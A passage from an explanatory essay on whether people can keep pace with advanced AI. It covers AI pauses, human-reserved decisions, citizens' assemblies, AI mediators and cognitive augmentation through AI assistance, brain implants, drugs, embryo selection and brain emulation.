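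| A 60- to 90-day wait | AI research is fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay probably has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, so the AI can benefit from better methods when its training starts. These figures come from a model with very uncertain assumptions, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even so, the estimated effects are tiny compared with the time institutions need. Australia took about four years to correct a mistake in arithmetic, and US regulators took almost five months just to explain the crash of 2010. However, Anthropic delayed the training run to improve the AI's security and alignment, and six weeks may be useful for that.

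Lifland wants governments and companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if others stopped. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so on his figures the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down alone for more than about a year. A slowdown long enough for courts, parliaments and schools to adapt would almost certainly need an agreement with China.

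### Decisions reserved for people

Another approach is to let AI advance but keep certain decisions in human hands. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". He also urged governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

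The hardest part is making the oversight informed. Suppose an AI system proposes 40 targets an hour and an officer has to approve each one. She has 90 seconds per target, and if she rejects many, her superiors may ask why she is slowing everyone down. A law that only required her approval would be easy to obey and would protect almost nobody. To make her oversight informed, the law would also have to limit how many decisions she handles and ensure that rejecting targets doesn't harm her career.

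Reserving some decisions for people has another benefit, whether or not people decide better than machines. If only people may fire weapons, arrest suspects or pass sentence, the state still needs soldiers, police officers and judges. A government that ordered something monstrous would have to find enough people willing to do it. This preserves some of the state's dependence on people, which Kulveit and colleagues think has protected citizens.

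A state with reserved decisions may act more slowly than a rival without them, and in war that could be a strong reason to abandon the rule. Leo XIV seems to recognise this, because he called it "most urgent" to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles for AI into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). Reserving decisions is easier in areas where states compete less, such as criminal sentencing, where delays don't put a country at risk of losing a war.

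### Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people at random and give them time to study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. Only this group, which resembles the wider population, needs to understand the question. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion, then recommended allowing it. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

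In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Compared with a control group of 844, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may be unusually open-minded, so the whole electorate might not respond as well.

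In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with several thousand people in the United Kingdom. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI mediator drafted statements it predicted the whole group would accept. Members ranked the statements and criticised the top one, which the AI then revised. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

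The human mediators were other participants, so we don't know how the system would compare with a professional. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. But it could work with many groups at once, which human mediators can't easily do. The company that builds such a system would have some influence over which compromises people see, so letting groups choose between several mediators would be safer.

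A citizens' assembly's effect depends on who has to listen to it. Ireland's constitution can be changed only by referendum, so voters made the final decision. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. Even if its members understand the subject well, an assembly that can only advise does little for people whose government no longer needs them.

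Assemblies are also slow. If a government's AI systems drafted a thousand regulations a year, and each took an assembly five weekends, the country would need about a hundred assemblies meeting almost every weekend. It would make more sense to use them for the few questions that shape the rest, such as what a pension system is meant to achieve or which decisions a machine may never make. Other people would still have to check whether the regulations did what the assemblies asked.

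## Whether people could keep up by raising their own abilities

Citizens' assemblies give people more time to understand a question but do not make them think faster. Cognitive augmentation would raise people's mental abilities with tools, implants, drugs or genetic methods. Its supporters disagree about what it is for.

### Three reasons to want it

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help people understand complex problems as fully as they needed to and then solve them. Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, treated people's tools, language, methods and training as parts of one system, so improving any part could improve their thinking. He had people write with a pencil tied to a brick to show how much a tool matters.

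Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. A year later he argued that people would have to connect their brains to technology to avoid "being left behind and being effectively useless, or like a pet" (Forlini, 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*). He thinks the main obstacle to keeping up is how slowly people communicate. He said that without a faster connection, an AI would find dealing with a person "like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024).

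Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think advanced AI will probably kill everyone if companies build it soon. They want smarter researchers to work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably want what its makers intend. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody today is close to solving this problem, and that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds good. They think people a step or two beyond Einstein might be able to tell the difference, but they don't expect such people to win a race against AI. They think the researchers would need years or decades, and that governments must first shut down the companies at the frontier.

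In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), a blogger who shares their worry, gives a short argument for augmentation. Making people less intelligent wouldn't make human extinction less likely, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. This is a version of Nick Bostrom's "reversal test", under which anyone who opposes a change must explain why the present level is best.

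The argument leaves out who becomes more intelligent and when. Cleverer engineers could build dangerous AI sooner, before anyone had made it safe. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu similarly warned in 2008 that faster scientific progress would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this problem by asking for the shutdown first.

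### Thinking with AI

The easiest way to augment someone's thinking is to give them an AI system to think with, and millions of people already have one. But this may not let them keep up, because a person with AI may do far better than a person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

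The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Two tasks from the same research team show this, with the AI equally accurate on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person improves on the AI's answers only by correcting more mistakes than they introduce. People who know birds well can tell when the AI has misidentified one. People who are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell when the AI is wrong about one, so they sometimes overrule it when it is right. As AI improves, people have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers they might wrongly overrule. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

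The experiments used AI systems that are now very old, and in most of them people chose between fixed options. In the few where people created something, a person and an AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this could have been due to chance. The results were less encouraging in Conlon and Schwardmann's newer market in computer games, where games made by AI alone sold for more than those people made with AI.

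*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini, with questions on science, factual research, long texts and lie detection. The AI got 68.9% right, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then used the confidence of the people and the AI to estimate which was more likely to be right on each question, and took that answer. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone.

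People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would therefore have given a score of 77.8%, but there was no reliable way to choose, because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The people were online volunteers, not experts, so specialists might have caught more mistakes. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was far from the strongest model available in 2026, and a stronger one would probably have made fewer mistakes for people to catch.

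Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But their lead over the AI was less than one question on a 122-question test, and they improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions. The researchers did not detect any improvement in people's ability to notice when both suggestions were wrong.

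Medicine is a counterexample. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because doctors and AI systems made different mistakes. The answers were given independently and then combined, so no doctor could wrongly overrule an AI system. People can therefore improve the result even when they are less accurate than AI on average, as long as they know things the AI doesn't and somebody combines the answers well.

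It is uncertain how long people working with AI will do better than AI alone. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, teams of people and computers could still beat computers playing alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Today, a person who overrules a chess program usually makes the move worse.

Even experts don't always gain from using AI tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial in which tools from early 2025 made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower when they worked on code they knew very well. Today's tools are much better, but partly because they require less from the programmer.

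These trials measure correct answers or time, while Engelbart wanted comprehension. Someone can score a point by accepting a correct suggestion without understanding the problem any better. But AI can also explain things, which seemed to help some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. So AI may serve Engelbart's aim quite well when people are willing to use it as a teacher, even if it does little for Musk's.

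### Reading speech from the brain

A brain-computer interface bypasses the hands and mouth. Forlini describes Neuralink's implant as a disc about the size of a quarter with 64 wires, each thinner than a human hair. A robot places it in the brain through a hole in the skull. When a nearby neuron fires, electrodes along the wires pick up a tiny electrical pulse.

To restore speech, surgeons place electrodes in brain areas that control the lips, tongue and throat. Suppose a man who can no longer talk tries to say "I have a sharp pain". His muscles don't respond, but the neurons in those areas still fire. A computer counts the pulses at each electrode many times a second, and a program called a decoder turns the pattern into probabilities for each speech sound. The decoder was trained on sentences he tried to say earlier. If the sounds fit "pain" and "bane" about equally well, a language model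 picks the word that makes more sense after "sharp".

In 2023 a Stanford team led by Francis Willett reached 62 words a minute this way, with about one word in four wrong. Results since then are much more accurate. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, has used his implant to produce about 2 million words without researchers present, and to work full time. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a faster result from one person's first week with its implant. The Chinese outlet ifeng notes in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) that the company hasn't published a full paper or described the test, and plans to recruit only about six people for the study.

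Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a related method, in which people imagine typing and attempt the finger movements. Calibrating the device took as few as 30 sentences.

| System | Words a minute | Errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words | One person |
| UC Davis, 2026 | 56 | About 1% in controlled tests | One person, over years of use at home |
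| Brown University, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% of words | The faster of two people |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% of words | One person in his or her first week |

UC Davis researchers can also turn brain signals into a voice without converting them to text first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that the delay was 10 milliseconds and that listeners could make out 94% of the words after the team reanalysed its data. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS sang a scale.

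Few people have these devices. By November 2026 about 26 people had Neuralink's implant and 15 had Synchron's, which doesn't require opening the skull. Paradromics (2026), another American company, implanted its first long-term device in June, and by September the recipient was talking to her grandchildren on the phone. No brain implant of this kind is on sale in the United States. Chad Bouton, who runs a company that makes a wearable device for restoring movement, told Forlini he expects the first approval in perhaps three or four years.

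These results are a huge gain for people who can't speak. They don't yet offer healthy people anything, because the devices require brain surgery and ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, twice Neuralink's best figure. The devices may well become faster than speech, but it isn't obvious how much that would help.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

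They ask how much someone's choices narrow down the possible outcomes of a task. A very fast typist writes 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader could guess most of the letters from what came before. So:

10 characters a second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits a second

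The same approach gives a similar figure for very different tasks. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded may memorise it in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of it.

If the estimate is right, Musk has misidentified the obstacle. He contrasts people, who communicate at a few bits a second, with AI systems that could exchange terabits. But a terabit connection to a person who makes choices at 10 bits a second would be idle almost all the time. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that Musk might as well use a telephone. By the same calculation, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second, already more than half the supposed limit.

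Paradromics advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second for its device. It obtained the figure by playing sounds to sheep and working out from their brain signals which sounds they had heard. The benchmark therefore measures how much the device can read, and is not evidence that the sheep were thinking at that speed.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes between the signals an implant records, those a computer can decode, and those the person means to express. Each group may be only part of the one before. While choosing a word, people briefly activate others that they reject. A device that sent them all would be faster, but much of what it sent wouldn't be what the person wanted to say. Someone has to confirm the message, which takes time.

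There are good objections to the estimate, though. Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. A typist's mind might form plans much faster than her fingers can carry them out. Experiments with fingers couldn't reveal this, but evidence from implants could. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) cites Neuralink's figures for moving a cursor, which are 8 to 10 bits a second for able-bodied people with a mouse and just over 10 for one of the company's implant users. So far, bypassing the hand has let people match its rate but hardly exceed it. But the devices are new, and the cursor task may limit the score.

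Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied in 2025 that the brain handles far more than 10 bits a second when it controls the body. A skilled pianist, for example, continuously adjusts dozens of muscles. Zheng and Meister count only the choices that change the outcome of the task, so their figure excludes the rest of this muscle control. This is a strong objection to the claim that the brain is slow, but a weaker one to the claim that deliberate choice is slow. The latter claim matters more for anyone hoping to exchange ideas with an AI.

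The number of bits in a message is also a poor measure of how much it means. If Dorota says "it's burning again" to a doctor who knows the patient, she sends a few dozen bits at most, but the doctor can draw on years of notes and training to interpret them.

Bits per second don't measure how well someone thinks. Terence Tao and a first-year student might type at the same speed, for example. If the estimate is right, it is strong evidence against the idea that a faster connection would let people keep up, but it doesn't rule out people thinking better at the same speed.

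Some people hope that implants could write knowledge into the brain. Jiang doubts this will work for physical skills, because a pianist's brain signals fit her own hands and someone with different hands would still have to practise. Implants may speed up that practice by giving better feedback. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. Stimulating the brain can already produce sensations such as touch, but nobody knows how to use it to teach someone the proof of a theorem.

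### Drugs and schooling

Drugs are the cheapest way to alter a brain directly, but the results are poor. In a 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people stimulants or a placebo, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit. People on the drugs tried harder and spent longer, but their choices were less systematic and slightly worse.

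Ordinary education has done better. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled studies covering more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of school raised IQ scores by one to five points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Pupils may get better at tests without becoming much better thinkers, but the same doubt applies to every other method that researchers judge by IQ.

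### Choosing embryos

During fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and transfer one. Parents can have each embryo's DNA tested and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that one testing company, Heliospect, was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and promising a gain of more than six IQ points.

The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

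gain = E(n) × s

E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. The other factor, s, is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the couple's own embryos.

Siblings differ less than strangers, because they get their genes from the same two parents. If a genetic test explains a share R² of the differences in IQ across the population, then

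s = 15 × √(R² / 2)

A large genetic study by James Lee and colleagues (2018) produced scores that explained 7 to 10% of the differences in performance on cognitive tests. At 10%, s is about 3.35 points, so the best of ten embryos would have an expected advantage of about 5.2 points. An ideal test would capture all the genetic influences whose effects add together. If these explain half of the differences between people, s is 7.5 and the gain is about 11.5 points. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom reached the same figure in 2014.

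| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with a test that explains 10% | Gain with an ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 points | 18.8 points |

A gain of 5.2 IQ points would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 63rd percentile, and a gain of 11.5 points to about the 78th. Neither would make an average couple's child as intelligent as Einstein. Selecting from a hundred embryos instead of ten would add little, and most couples can't produce even ten healthy ones.

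The true gain today is probably smaller than 5.2 points. Part of a test's accuracy in the general population comes from differences between families, such as parents who pass on their genes and also fill the house with books. Embryos from one couple would grow up in the same house, so the test predicts less well among them. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the expected gain at about 2.5 points. Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the tests work worse for people without European ancestry. They also warned that selecting for one trait can raise the risk of an unwanted one, because many genes affect several traits.

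Larger gains would need methods that don't yet work in people. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells, so that laboratories could select over several generations without anyone being born in between. Researchers have produced mice using eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has had a child that way. Estimates of the gains from several rounds of selection also assume that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the observed range.

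Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing between embryos. This would be hard because thousands of variants influence intelligence, each very slightly. If an edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a laboratory would need a hundred successful edits to add ten points, and it would have to know which variants affect intelligence and which only tend to be inherited with those that do. Editing can also damage DNA elsewhere. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited at a single gene to protect them from HIV. The edits didn't come out as he had planned, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

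Time is a bigger obstacle than any of these. A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027, turn 20 in 2047, and might begin serious research a few years later. AI could help scientists build better genetic tests, but it couldn't make the children grow up faster. In the United States, only about one birth in forty follows this kind of fertility treatment, so even if every child born this way gained five points, the average for their generation would rise by about an eighth of a point.

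Embryo selection also doesn't raise anyone's abilities. If parents choose a different embryo, a different child is born, so neither Dorota nor anyone else alive today can use embryo selection to keep up.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas as eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who is born. A couple choosing among their own embryos is very different from twentieth-century eugenicists having governments sterilise people by force, but some of the criticism still applies. Ranking embryos by predicted intelligence can suggest that less intelligent people matter less, and if governments or insurers began to expect such tests, parents would have less choice. Savulescu thinks parents have good reason to choose the child who can expect the best life. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried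 that people whose parents had chosen their traits might not see their lives as fully their own.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab by an enhanced group. They think the risk is manageable if the group's members are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly and work in well-designed institutions. But nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic, so these safeguards suit enhancing adults much better than selecting embryos.

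### Copying a brain

Brain emulation is the most radical proposal. Scientists would scan someone's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, where the copy could think faster than the original and use more memory.

The hardest part so far has been mapping the connections between neurons. Researchers cut tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use AI to trace every neuron through the images.

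| What researchers have mapped | Size |
|---|---|
| The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* (1986) | 302 neurons |
| The brain of an adult fruit fly (2024) | About 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections |
| A cubic millimetre of human cortex (2024) | About 57,000 cells and 150 million connections |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) | About 200,000 cells and 520 million connections |

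A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would take up about 1.7 million petabytes.

Simulations have made progress too. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring into a simple computer model. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and start the fly feeding. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about 10 million neurons. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the team generated connections that matched what scientists know about mouse brains in general.

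A map of connections isn't enough to reproduce a mind. Electron microscope images don't directly show how strong each connection is, how hormones and other chemicals alter it, or how it changes when the animal learns. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't reproduce all its behaviour on a computer.

Even a perfect emulation might not help the person who was copied. Today's scanning methods destroy the tissue. If Dorota died and a copy of her worked at the clinic, philosophers would disagree about whether she had survived. If she lived, the copy would be another competitor, and it would know everything she knew.

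### Whether any of this is fast enough

The methods differ greatly in how soon they could matter.

| Method | Gain so far | Main limit | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a thinking aid | People do much better than they do alone | People add less as AI improves | Now |
| Brain implants | Up to 75 words a minute for people who can't speak | Surgery, and perhaps the speed of deliberate thought | For patients, around 2030; for healthy people, unknown |
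| Drugs | More effort, but no better results in the experiment above | They don't seem to add ability | Now |
| Embryo selection | A predicted 2.5 to 5 IQ points | Few embryos, weak tests and a long childhood | Late 2040s |
| Brain emulation | Partial models of a fly's brain | Missing data about how neurons behave | Unknown, probably decades |

In 2006 no computer could beat a good professional at Go. By 2026 AI systems were proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. A child whose parents selected an embryo at the start of that period would only just have reached university age by the end of it.

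A single improvement also helps only for a while if AI keeps improving. Suppose a worker and an AI system do equally well today, the AI's output doubles every year, and an implant multiplies the worker's output once by g. She stays ahead for

t = log₂(g) years

The implant would keep her ahead for one year if it doubled her output, and for about 3.3 years if it multiplied her output by ten. The one-year doubling time is an assumption, and AI progress could slow down or stop. But to keep up permanently, people would have to keep improving as fast as AI does, and none of these methods lets them do that. AI assistance comes closest because it improves whenever AI does, but the improvement is in the AI rather than in the person's own abilities.

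The genetic methods make sense only alongside a very long pause. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei has suggested would be too short for enhanced children to help. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that making people smarter isn't a plan for surviving AI breakthroughs in the next few years. Many people who would never support the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares call for might still support research on augmentation, but without the shutdown, that research wouldn't serve the purpose the two intend.

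### Who would get it and who could refuse

Musk has described Neuralink's long-term aim as a "democratization of intelligence", according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. Whether augmentation would spread intelligence more evenly depends on the method. A $50,000 fee for testing embryos favours the rich, whose children already have many advantages. AI assistants are far cheaper and have sometimes helped weaker workers most. In a 2023 study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, with little effect on the most experienced. Lee Sedol observed the opposite in Go, where the strongest players gained most, perhaps because support agents could use the AI's suggestions directly, while Go players have to learn from the AI and then play without it.

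Subsidies could make augmentation available to everyone, but then it would no longer give anyone an advantage over others. Suppose interpreters at a rival clinic get implants that let them work a third faster. Dorota may refuse one, but her clinic could then lose its contract. If every interpreter gets an implant, they will all have had brain surgery largely to gain an advantage over one another, which none of them would have. Patients would still benefit from the faster interpreting.

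Musk's argument relies on this pressure, since he urges people to connect their brains to machines to avoid being left behind. A choice that people make to avoid becoming useless is less free than it looks. A law could protect people who refuse, as some laws already stop employers from using genetic tests, but it would be much harder to protect them from being worse at the job.

Another problem is that implants can pick up more than people mean to express. Paradromics has found distinct patterns for attempted speech and for imagined speech, the inner voice people use without trying to talk. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, told Forlini that a device might one day work out what a hungry person wants to eat and order it. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, warns that a brain implant connected to a work computer could show an employer whether someone was concentrating. She doubts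 the public would accept employers punishing people based on brain data, but people have already got used to a good deal of monitoring at work.

A device can also outlast its maker's support. Second Sight sold a retinal implant that gave blind people some vision, then stopped supporting it after running into financial trouble. In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum found that more than 350 people had the obsolete implant. Someone who needed an implant to do their job would depend on its maker as well as their employer.

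### Staying employable or finding more meaning

So far, the people with the most to gain from implants are those whose bodies prevent them from doing what they want. Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. "I just draw in resources," he told Vance in *The Merge*, "and give nothing out." The implant let him control a computer by thinking, and he hoped taking part in the trial would help other people. Harrell's implant lets him work full time.

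Both men got back abilities that other people have, but Arbaugh also contributed something a healthy person couldn't have, because researchers needed a paralysed volunteer. That contribution came from being one of the first, since researchers will learn much less from the ten-thousandth person with an implant, even if that person benefits as much from it.

A healthy person who gets an implant to keep a job would stay competitive only until AI improved again, and might then need another operation. The implant might preserve the latent benefits of her job until then, but Danaher's worry that cyborgs would keep working under bad conditions applies to her.

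Augmentation looks more promising for people who want to understand. If a number theorist became clever enough to follow the whole of an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it wouldn't matter to her that the AI had found it first or that other people could follow it too. Even a modest improvement in her abilities, too small to let her compete with the AI, could be worth having.

The value of the understanding would depend largely on how people gained it. Tao learned from struggling with Bourgain's paper, and the struggle was part of what he valued. If a device put the same knowledge in someone's head overnight, that person might miss the experience of working it out, whereas an improvement that made people better at learning would still leave them something to work out.

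Dorota reads three of the forty languages the clinic's system works in. Suppose a safe treatment let her learn the other thirty-seven in a few years. She still couldn't check 500 conversations a day, and the clinic might not pay her to try. But she would understand what the patients were saying and could talk to them herself.
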